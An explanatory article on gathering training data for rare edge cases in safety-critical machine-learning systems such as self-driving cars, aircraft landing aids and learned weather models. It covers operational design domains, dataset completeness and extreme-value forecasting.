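# Collecting training data for rare edge cases in safety-critical systems

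## What edge cases are and how parameters change

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect records of a task, called *training data*, such as camera images of roads labeled with what they show. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called *weights* in a neural network, until the program's outputs agree with the records. Much of the work on safety-critical systems of this kind concerns self-driving cars, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers landing guidance, taxiing and detecting damage in aircraft parts in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

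A written specification defines what a conventional program must do on an icy road. For a learned component, the training data serve that purpose, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The Academies therefore want engineers to write requirements for the data before collecting any, whereas most machine-learning research starts from an existing dataset.

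A *parameter* is a quantity or condition of the vehicle or its surroundings that affects what happens or what the right action is, such as road friction, visibility, the speed of the car ahead, or who is directing traffic. (Researchers often use the same word for a network's weights, but that is a different meaning.) The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work, expressed as parameters and their permitted ranges. EASA includes the expected distribution of values within each range and allows one range to depend on another. For example, an ODD might permit 20 m/s on a dry road but only 12 m/s in heavy rain. The concept now also matters in law. UN News (2026) reported on a new UN regulation that requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, and GlobalAutoRegs lists ODDs among the subjects of the guidance for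 applying it.

An ODD is much less specific than a single situation on a road. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the steps between them: a description in words, then a range and distribution for each parameter, then a concrete scenario in which every parameter has one value. People can do the first two steps by hand. The paper describes producing a comprehensive set of concrete edge-case scenarios by hand as infeasible because there are so many possible values.

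### Edge cases and corner cases

An *edge case* is a situation that is missing from or under-represented in the training data, so the system may handle it wrongly. A *corner case* is a rare combination of individually ordinary conditions. It is also an edge case only if the system has not learned to handle it.

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* and found no unified definition of an edge case and no agreed threshold for how rare one has to be.

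The distinction between edge cases and corner cases owes much to Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years. He, Aaron Kane and Jen Black wrote the conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), which Koopman excerpted on his blog as *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). Their example of a corner case is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions. They count the combination as an edge case only if it is infrequent and also novel, meaning that the conditions together affect the system in a way that none of them does alone. For example, if glare hides the pedestrian from the camera until the car is 30 m away, the late detection may be survivable on dry asphalt but not on ice. If a system copes with the combination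 without special design work, the combination is only a corner case.

Koopman has since dropped the novelty requirement. His essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, written amid robotaxi recalls, treats anything missing from or under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even common objects. High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose training routes avoided construction zones. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) says that what people consider rare or extreme is irrelevant.

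The newer usage is better for someone building a dataset because it refers to something they can inspect. However, Koopman adds that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect means, by definition, that the vehicle encountered an edge case. Taken literally, that makes the claim impossible to test. A system can also fail in a situation with ample data, for instance because the labels were wrong, and more records with the same labels would not help.

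Other definitions depend on the number of parameters involved. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the term as one rare but plausible parameter value, while BSI's *Corner case* (2020) requires a rare combination of two or more. Rahmani and colleagues, drawing on *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case* (Vater, Sonntag and colleagues, 2023), give exceptionally low visibility as an example of an edge case, and moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking together as an example of a corner case. EASA also distinguishes between one parameter and several, but its corner case requires a rare value for *every* parameter involved. Under that definition, moderate rain on a curve in dense traffic is not a corner case because each value is common, and an auditor who checked the parameters one at a time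 would pass a dataset that lacked this combination.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) avoid the counting by defining corner cases through probability in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. An input x with correct label y is a corner case (their term also covers edge cases) if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the labelled records in the training set. Fog therefore stops being a corner case once the training set includes it. They point out that an older scheme, based on examples that people find difficult, classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have systems that operate only in jams. The drawback of their definition is that somebody has to estimate P. Two photographs of the same street never match in every pixel, so almost any new image has a probability near zero until an engineer has chosen a measure of similarity and a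 threshold.

### Four ways in which data can be missing

The plainest gap is a value that nobody recorded, and braking shows how much can depend on it. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². On a level road the tyres can apply a braking force of at most μmg, where g = 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration of gravity and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the tyres grip. The car stops when force times distance equals the energy it started with, which gives a braking distance of

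d = v² / (2μg).

A car braking from 20 m/s (72 km/h) takes about 25 m to stop on dry asphalt, where the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, and about 204 m on ice, where μ is 0.1. Neither figure includes the distance the car covers before the brakes act.

Suppose a developer records thousands of stops at many speeds, all on dry roads. Every record fits d ≈ 0.064v², and a learning algorithm can match that curve almost perfectly. But no one could learn from these records alone that 0.064 stands for 1/(2μg) and grows as μ falls. Adding more dry-road records therefore won't enable the algorithm to predict the 204 m stopping distance on ice, which an engineer who knows the formula can calculate without any records from icy roads.

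Testing on more records from the same roads would not reveal the problem. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set, and by that definition the dry-road system would generalise very well. On ice, a car that used the system's prediction and braked 30 m before a pedestrian would still be travelling at about 18 m/s when it reached them.

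Unrecorded values can lie between recorded ones as well as at the extremes. Koopman imagines a dataset with one cluster of records from dry days and another from wet days. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters. A damp road, after the rain has stopped, lies between them, and the system may treat it arbitrarily as dry or wet. A check of the smallest and largest values in the dataset would miss the damp road.

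A dataset can also contain familiar values but lack a combination of them. Suppose there is ice on 1 drive in 100, a low sun ahead on 1 in 50 and a pedestrian in the roadway on 1 in 200. If the three are independent, they coincide on one drive in a million. A dataset of 10,000 drives would then hold about 100 with ice, 200 with a low sun and 50 with a pedestrian in the roadway, but very probably none with all three. Independence is a poor assumption here because winter brings both ice and a low sun, so the true rate could be much higher. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey of practitioners in which 59% of responses mentioned too little diversity in corner cases. One respondent gave the example of a car driving at high speed in heavy fog at night that suddenly meets a black animal.

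A *hidden parameter* affects the outcome although nobody measures or records it. Koopman notes that oil, sand or a spilled liquid can make a dry road slippery. The camera image may look much like that of a clean road, so the dataset may contain slippery stops that are not labelled as such. If 99 in 100 stops that look identical have μ = 0.8 and the remaining one has μ = 0.1, an algorithm that minimises squared error will predict the mean stopping distance, about 27 m. That is nearly right for the 99 but about 177 m too short for the other. More records of the same kind only make the 27 m estimate more precise, so the developer has to measure friction or something from which it can be inferred.

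EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that satisfy every listed parameter of the operational design domain (ODD), but that engineers would have placed outside it if they had listed one more. Schmidt and colleagues similarly distinguish situations in which the current sensor data lack necessary context, such as when a child may step out from behind a parked car.

The last kind of gap is a changed relation, in which the same scene now calls for a different action. Drivers go on a green light, but they must stop if a police officer at the junction signals them to, even though the light is still green. Adding more records from ordinary junctions strengthens the wrong response, because those records pair green with going. Koopman gives a similar pair of cases involving a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any good training set. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole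 of a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

Statisticians separate P(x), how often each input occurs, from P(y | x), the right response to a given input. Encountering ice after collecting data only on dry roads is a change in P(x), and so is encountering a new combination of parameter values. The officer directing traffic changes P(y | x) if x includes only the light and the lanes. If the dataset also records who is directing traffic, the same event is a rare combination. A change in how often a hidden parameter takes a certain value can also look like a change in P(y | x). If spills became more common, and slippery stops went from 1% to 20% of those outwardly identical stops, the mean stopping distance would rise from 27 m to about 61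 m with no visible change in the road. *Parameter change* includes both a parameter taking a new value or combination and a change in how the inputs relate to the right action.

### What "rare" can mean

The word "rare" conflates how often a condition occurs, how severe its consequences are, and how well the data cover it. High-visibility vests are common and matter a great deal, but may be absent from the data. An odd object far from the road is uncommon but doesn't affect driving, so Rahmani and colleagues count it as an anomaly but not an edge case.

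Risk combines frequency and severity, and the National Academies define it as harm multiplied by probability. If scraping a kerb costs €200 and happens on one trip in a thousand, the risk is €0.20 per trip. If a crash costs €5 million and happens on one trip in ten million, the risk is €0.50 per trip, even though the crash is ten thousand times less frequent. The actual outcome of an event does not fully determine its severity. A *near miss*, an event that almost became an accident, should be counted with accidents because the difference between them is luck.

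Frequencies also mislead when engineers look at them one at a time. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very many kinds of event are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the risk. If there are 10,000 kinds of event and each occurs once in 10 million km, the fleet meets one of them every 1,000 km on average, and a developer who fixes a hundred kinds has removed only 1% of the problem. In a 2019 post, Koopman makes this argument against fixing edge cases one by one as they appear. He adds that they may arrive in bunches. For example, a blizzard affects every vehicle in the area, and unusual costumes fill the streets on Halloween. A low yearly average can therefore hide a large number of events on a single night.

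Coverage has two senses, which can conflict. A dataset is *representative* if conditions occur in it as often as engineers expect them to occur in use. It is *complete* if it contains every condition, and every combination of conditions, that the requirements call for. If roads are rarely icy, a representative dataset may contain few or no icy drives. Deliberately adding them makes the dataset more complete but less representative.

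### Learning from one fixed distribution

Most learning algorithms search for the weights that minimize the average error over the training records, so each condition counts in proportion to its share of those records. If none of the records are from ice, an error of 178 m on ice adds nothing to the average, and nothing in the procedure reduces it. This does no harm as long as the vehicle meets the same mix of conditions in use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data the system meets in use. An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike those in the training data.

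A distribution shift can occur without any such input. If a fleet moves from a city with ice on 1% of days to one with ice on 20%, its average error can rise even if it encounters no new conditions. An input can also be inside the ODD but out of distribution, as an icy road is when the ODD permits ice and the dataset has none.

The National Academies write that algorithms and theory built on a single unchanging distribution break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". One remedy is to look for a single model that performs acceptably under many distributions, but the Academies warn that it may be extremely conservative. For example, the braking formula limits a car that always drives as if the road were icy, and must stop within 25 m, to about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The Academies expect better results from mixing several models or switching between them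 as conditions change. The car would then have to detect ice before it needs to brake.

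## Listing the conditions the data must cover

Engineers need a list of conditions to judge whether a dataset is complete. To write it, developers first state the task and work out how a wrong output could cause harm. They then write the operational design domain (ODD) as parameters with ranges, turn the ranges into requirements for the data, and record every omission with its reason. They usually repeat some of these steps, because a gap found late can force a change to the ODD.

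Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, followed most of these steps for a camera system that helps aircraft land. Their dataset, Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), combines synthetic images with footage from real landings.

### The task and its hazards

The landing system estimates an aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Cappi and colleagues divide this task into three stages. A neural network draws a box around the runway in the camera image, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a third uses geometry to calculate the position and orientation from the corners. LARD provides data only for the first stage, where a correct box contains the whole runway with a set margin on each side.

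*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), explains in detail how to derive safety requirements for each stage of machine learning development. AMLAS is a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole system and work out which failures of the learned component could contribute to an accident.

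In one example, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. At 50 m, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Engineers translate this requirement into numbers so that they can test a network against it. The component must locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so in every lighting condition the car will meet and whatever the person's pose, so the data must vary in both lighting and pose.

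A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on a rare group. Suppose 2% of the people in a test set use wheelchairs, and a detector finds 95% of everyone else but no wheelchair users. It still detects 93.1% of people overall. The National Academies therefore recommend setting an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where errors do more harm.

### Writing the ODD as ranges

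Cappi and colleagues took the geometry of a landing from aeronautical standards and described it with six parameters, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, later revised the dataset, and five people worked on both papers. Their ranges still differ considerably:

| Parameter | 2024 range | 2026 range |
| --- | --- | --- |
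| Distance along the approach | about 150 m to 5.6 km | 280 m to 6 km |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction) | ±10° | ±24°, narrowing to ±18.5° near the runway |
| Pitch (nose down or up) | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll (banking) | ±10° | ±30° far out, then ±15°, then ±10° near the runway |

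A dataset with no approach steeper than 3.8° could pass as complete under the 2024 ranges but would have a gap under the 2026 ranges. The later ODD also makes the permitted roll depend on distance. Bougacha and colleagues introduced such changes after finding that the first version's sampling produced unrealistic landings.

A range of distances also needs a reference point. Cappi and colleagues measure from the aiming point, which is 300 m beyond the start of the runway. Their range, taken literally, includes positions up to about 150 m past the start, where a forward-facing camera can no longer see the whole runway, even though they require the whole runway to be visible. Bougacha and colleagues measure from the start of the runway and stop 280 m short of it.

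### Turning ranges into data requirements

Hawkins and colleagues want requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. *Relevance* is how closely the records match the intended use. For example, the camera positions must be representative of those on the real vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road. A *completeness* requirement might call for all times of day, with sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting in towns. *Accuracy* includes the labels, and one requirement is that labellers mark each pedestrian at the point closest to the roadway. *Balance* is the distribution of records across conditions, and it needs checking for more than the categories the system predicts. They cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

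The developers must then justify in writing why data that meet these requirements would be enough to build a safe model. A separate team collects the final verification data and looks for realistic ways to make the system fail. Hawkins and colleagues expect this team to find combinations that ordinary collection misses, such as fog, rain and ice with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road. However, the developers do not see the verification data, so they cannot use it to train the system to handle a rare combination that appears only there, even if testing exposes a failure.

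For the runway dataset, Cappi and colleagues also had to translate flight angles into properties of the image, because the network receives only pictures. They used the camera's geometry to work out where the runway can appear, and they sorted the possible contents of an image by their importance to a human expert. The runway's shape and main markings are essential. The control tower or tyre marks on the runway may help, but the detector must also work without them. Vegetation and nearby mountains should make no difference.

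This translation helped Cappi and colleagues find that few images contained a large runway, even though the sampled aircraft positions spanned the whole approach cone. They warn that this gap may bias learning for aircraft close to landing. It may have arisen because a runway looks large only in the last part of the approach.

### Recording what is left out

Cappi and colleagues restricted the operational design domain to runways with a standard pattern of stripes at the start, and to positions from which the aircraft could be approaching only one runway. An object detector cannot tell by itself which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. The restriction made the task easier, but according to Bougacha and colleagues, the first version covered only single-runway airports, while airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

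Another restriction came from the software. Labelling enough real images would have cost too much, so the team generated most of them with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They judged this limitation non-critical and narrowed the ODD to clear daylight. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and lighting, and called the restriction obsolete. Bougacha and colleagues still kept it in 2026 because some of their image sources could not show night or bad weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also describes an ODD limited to clear daylight, partly because of the image generator's constraints. If the reason is not written down, a later developer might assume that the restriction was based on a careful judgement about where the detector is safe.

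If the ODD excludes a condition, something must also stop the system from operating in it. An aircraft or car whose ODD excludes fog has to detect fog, and the National Academies warn that a learned component used for this will make its own errors.

Some conditions must stay in the operational design domain (ODD) even when the dataset has no real recordings of them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, which is a safety concern but not practicable to collect data on. They require developers to give a clear rationale for the gap. The event stays in the ODD because developers cannot limit a car on public streets to places where no child will run out.

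AMLAS lets developers add simulated data, or data from a similar system, when real collection is too dangerous. They must then identify how the simulation differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety. To cover a running child who is visible for only a second, a developer might combine recordings of children walking near slow traffic with simulated crossings at higher speeds. The developer would then have to explain why a detector trained on those would recognise the running child. If they cannot, the safety case needs another measure, such as a lower speed or a separate sensor that does not rely on learning, because documenting the gap for an assessor does not improve the detector.

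### Deriving the boundaries from recorded data

Experts working down from hazards can list ice without having a single record of it. They find it much harder to specify how parameters limit one another, for example how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the other direction and calculate the ODD from past records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are parameter values. The method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, proceeds as follows:

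1. Engineers label the records as inside or outside the ODD, and set aside some of the inside records for step 6.
2. The software merges the remaining inside records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish. Hours spent in one unchanging state then count as one condition.
3. Each remaining record xᵢ gets a score that is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 further away. With one parameter, the score is αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²). The width wᵢ is larger where records lie close together, so an isolated record extends the ODD only slightly.
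4. The software combines the scores into α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). For example, two nearby records that each give a point a score of 0.5 together give it 0.75.
5. If a record labelled as outside scores above a chosen limit, the software narrows the curve that contributes most to that score. It repeats this until every outside record is below the limit.
6. The records set aside in step 1 determine the threshold for membership. Engineers choose what share of valid new records they are willing to exclude by mistake, such as 10%, and a condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches the resulting threshold.

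Christensen and colleagues first tested their method on artificial domains with known boundaries, including a ring, two separate blobs and a banana shape. They compared it with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. They measured overlap as the area shared by the estimated and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. For the banana, the overlap was 0.775 with their method and 0.338 with the hull. For the ring, it was 0.892 with their method and 0.898 with the hull, although the hull wrongly included the hole.

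They then used data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. The intended ODD was already known, so they could check the result with a million test points. Over 99% of the points the method accepted were in the ODD. But with the threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of valid points, it accepted only 59% of them for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% applies to new records that resemble the old ones, whereas many of the test points were in parts of the ODD that the recorded flights didn't cover.

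That is a serious limitation for anyone looking for edge cases. Given Koopman's separate clusters of dry and wet records, a convex hull would include the damp road between them, while this method could leave it out. Leaving it out accurately describes the existing data and draws attention to the gap, but using the result to define what the data must cover would remove damp roads from the requirements because nobody had recorded any. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method omits valid conditions missing from the records and keeps unsafe conditions present in them. They intend it to support expert judgement, especially where there is little of it.

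The National Academies also want data analysis combined with expert analysis of the domain. One way is to list the conditions that are in the experts' ODD but outside the region derived from the records. These conditions still have to be collected, or excluded with a reason. In the collision-avoidance test, most of the valid points that the method rejected were of this kind.

### What practitioners reported

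For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people with experience of machine learning for critical systems. Eight worked at five companies, in fields including cars and telecommunications, and two were academics. Six of the ten described a lack of requirements for data variety and of criteria for completeness. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another recalled a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked what it meant. Five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. Some teams selected data according to habits that nobody had properly documented.

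In 2025, the National Academies similarly concluded that developers need to specify how much training data a component requires and along which dimensions it must vary, and that they need new tools to do so. Developers can already collect some trial data for a scenario, plot accuracy against the number of records, and extrapolate to estimate how many they need. But they can only do this for scenarios already on the list. The Academies call principal component analysis a start toward finding how the data vary. This standard technique finds the directions in which records differ most. However, a condition that appears in one record out of 10,000 adds very little to the total variation, so the technique can easily miss it.

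Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on automotive and safety-critical AI. Practitioners developing foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which the system must behave safely. This criterion is closer to a list derived from hazards than a fixed percentage of night images would be. Gopinath and colleagues also found that different teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the chain connecting them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct. Both studies recruited small groups of people for their experience, so neither can establish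 how common these problems are.

### Parameters that nobody listed

The most damaging omission is a parameter that nobody thought of, because it is missing from the requirements and from every check made against them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. If nobody has listed whether a sign is painted or electronic, a developer could collect examples of every combination using only painted signs. The dataset would pass the check but cover only half of the 33,712 combinations that exist once that parameter is included. A test set built from the same list would also contain no electronic signs, and a monitor that checked only the listed parameters would not flag an electronic sign as unusual. More refined coverage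 measures have the same weakness if they start from the same list.

The validity of a learned component depends on the assumption that its training data vary in every important direction. No test on the available data can confirm this assumption, and the National Academies conclude that developers cannot fully check it before deployment. They suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and they consider good agreement between the teams an important sign that the requirements are valid. But teams with the same training and experience may well overlook the same parameter. Disagreements are more informative because each one points to a condition that at least one team missed.

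Developers can also examine what a trained model relies on. The Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Cappi and colleagues propose a similar analysis for the runway detector. If the detector relies on surrounding vegetation, the developers should change the training data or retrain it. If it mistakes a highway for a runway, they can add cars and central barriers to a list of features that rule out a runway. This analysis can uncover unlisted parameters that vary in the data, but not ones that have the same value in every record. To find those, developers have to look beyond their own dataset, for instance to other operators' accident reports or to statistical forecasts of conditions not yet recorded.

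## Forecasting conditions that have not been recorded

Experts can list a flooded road as a hazard without any data, but estimating how often a fleet will meet one, or what a car will do on it, requires records of some kind. A forecast has to extend those records to conditions they don't cover. Engineers can fit a curve to the largest recorded values and extend it. They can train a model on milder events and test whether it also predicts severe ones. They can also record a system at several values of a parameter, such as friction, and extrapolate to a new value. Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers have decades of global records and can withhold extreme events to check the predictions.

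### Extending the tail of recorded values

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to design flood defences for storms larger than any on record. They choose a high threshold u, keep only the records above it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which those records exceed the threshold:

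P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ has the same units as X and describes how far a typical record goes beyond the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly larger values become rarer. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly than the exponential. If ξ is negative, y cannot exceed σ/|ξ|. A theorem shows that, for most ordinary distributions, the amounts above a high enough threshold approximately follow this formula, whatever the distribution looks like at lower values.

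This table gives the share of records above the threshold that go at least a given distance beyond it:

| Distance beyond the threshold | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 (exponential) | ξ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 scale unit | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| 2 scale units | 7.8% | 13.5% | 18.6% |
| 3 scale units | 1.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 scale units | 0 | 0.0045% | 0.41% |

The three tails are similar near the threshold, where most of the records are. Ten scale units above it, the exponential tail gives a probability of 4.5 in 100,000, and the tail with shape 0.2 gives 4.1 in 1,000, about 90 times more. Limited data may fit both of these tails. For example, if an engineer has 100 records above the threshold and estimates ξ as 0.2, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√100 = 0.12. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, which includes the exponential tail (ξ = 0). With the scale held fixed,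 the ends of that interval give probabilities of less than 1 in 100,000 and about 2 in 100 at the same distance.

This uncertainty affects whether a developer might wait to record a condition or would have to simulate it. If 50 records a year exceed the threshold, a condition ten scale units above it would occur about once in 5 years with ξ = 0.2, but about once in 440 years with an exponential tail.

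A single new event can change the estimate substantially. The US weather agency NOAA included Hurricane Harvey when it revised its Texas rainfall estimates in 2018. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the 24-hour rainfall with a 1% yearly chance around Houston by more than 3 inches (76 mm). The new figure was comparable to the one older maps gave for a storm with a 0.2% yearly chance.

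Lowering the threshold provides more records, but the theorem may not apply at the lower threshold. Another version of the method, which fits the largest value in each block of time, has a similar problem. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,750 simulated years of climate in which the estimated shape kept falling as the blocks got longer, and yearly maxima gave biased results. Few vehicle developers have enough records to detect such a bias.

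### Estimating crashes from near misses

Crashes are too rare to count over a short period, but near misses are common, so road-safety researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses. They often measure how close a near miss came to a crash by *time to collision*, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. An older technique estimates the expected number of crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), one advantage of extreme value theory is that it drops this ratio and estimates the risk from how the closeness of near misses varies.

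*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) reverses the sign of time to collision, so that more dangerous encounters have larger values, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above a threshold. The tail of the fitted distribution gives the probability of a crash, which is an encounter whose time to collision reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. A crash, at zero seconds, is then five scale units beyond the threshold. An exponential tail (shape 0) gives 6.7 crashes per 1,000 near misses, and a tail with shape −0.1 gives about one. With shape −0.2, the tail ends at zero, so the forecast is no crashes. The forecast for a junction with 1,000 near misses a year could therefore be about seven crashes a year, one or none, depending on the shape, which 100 near misses would determine only to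 within about 0.2 either way.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes an early application from 2006, in which Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated right-angle crashes at urban junctions from *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other arriving there. The estimate doesn't use crash records, so researchers can use them as an independent check, but the check is weak for a single junction. If the police recorded four crashes in five years, the 95% interval for the underlying five-year average is about 1.1 to 10.2 crashes, so forecasts of two and nine would both pass. A convincing comparison needs many junctions or many years.

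Self-driving cars now supply much of the data for these forecasts. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes how Anis and colleagues (2025) calculated times to collision from automated vehicles' perception data and used them to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A 2026 extension added road properties and near misses between vehicles and roadside structures.

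All of these estimates assume that the process varies smoothly enough for frequent events to indicate the rate of rarer ones. That is plausible if a crash is a near miss in which the driver braked slightly later, but much less plausible if crashes and near misses have different causes. For example, a self-driving car might brake late for the pedestrians it detects and not brake at all for the few it misses. A month of its near misses may consist almost entirely of late braking, so the fitted tail would describe late braking even though most of the car's crashes could come from missed pedestrians. Similarly, near misses recorded in summer don't show how much worse they would be on ice.

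Even an accurate estimate of a distribution's tail gives only the rate of extreme conditions. An engineer might learn that fog reduces visibility below 20 m once in ten years and set the operational design domain (ODD) accordingly, but would still have no camera images of such fog to train on.

### Training on milder events

A learned model might do more, if the relations it picks up from mild events also hold for severe ones. Researchers can test this directly with learned weather models, which predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then repeat the step using their own output. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from the training data of one such model, FourCastNet,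 and then tested it on the strongest ones.

They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. From the years 1979 to 2015 they made five training sets:

| Training set | What the team removed |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All records with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which is roughly Category 3 to 5; 25% of the data |
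| Random | The same amount of data, but no strong cyclones |
| No Western Pacific | Records with strong cyclones in the Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Records with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic |

The team trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all. The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each cyclone from 51 slightly different starting states. That gave 5,100 forecasts per training set for each of two starting times, one before and one after the storm passed 988 hPa.

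Models trained on the full and random sets predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Their similar results show that losing a quarter of the data did little harm by itself. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening when started at the earlier time, but it slowed near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When started at the later time, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

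Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows what this would mean for a warning. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Models trained on the full and random sets each produced 255 forecasts, almost all of which reached Category 5 pressure. All the forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa, which indicated a moderate Category 3 storm, and they contained no sign of an error. These models matched the others on global weather, cyclone paths and weak cyclones, so an average accuracy score would not have revealed the failure.

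Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean had a much smaller effect. The models trained without Western Pacific cyclones predicted strengthening for all the Western Pacific test storms, and those trained without North Atlantic cyclones did the same for the North Atlantic test storms. Many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from models trained on the full set. The models had evidently learned something from strong cyclones in other oceans.

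Pressure below 988 hPa was also common in the set without strong cyclones, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach it. Those records did not help. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive a winter storm, and pressure relates to wind differently in each. This training set would have passed a check of its minimum and maximum pressures. Coverage depends on whether the dataset contains an equally severe event with the same mechanism.

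The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme event. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but describe this as speculation.

### Later tests on record weather

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines an apparent success by two learned weather models, GraphCast and AIFS. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm, but both models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The paper contrasts *extrapolation*, learning from weaker storms in the same place, with *translocation*, learning from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere.

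The researchers took the training records of similar storms outside Dubai, capped the rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours, and trained GraphCast further on the altered records. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's circulation correctly. They conclude that GraphCast had relied on translocation, which means applying what it learned from storms in other regions to Dubai.

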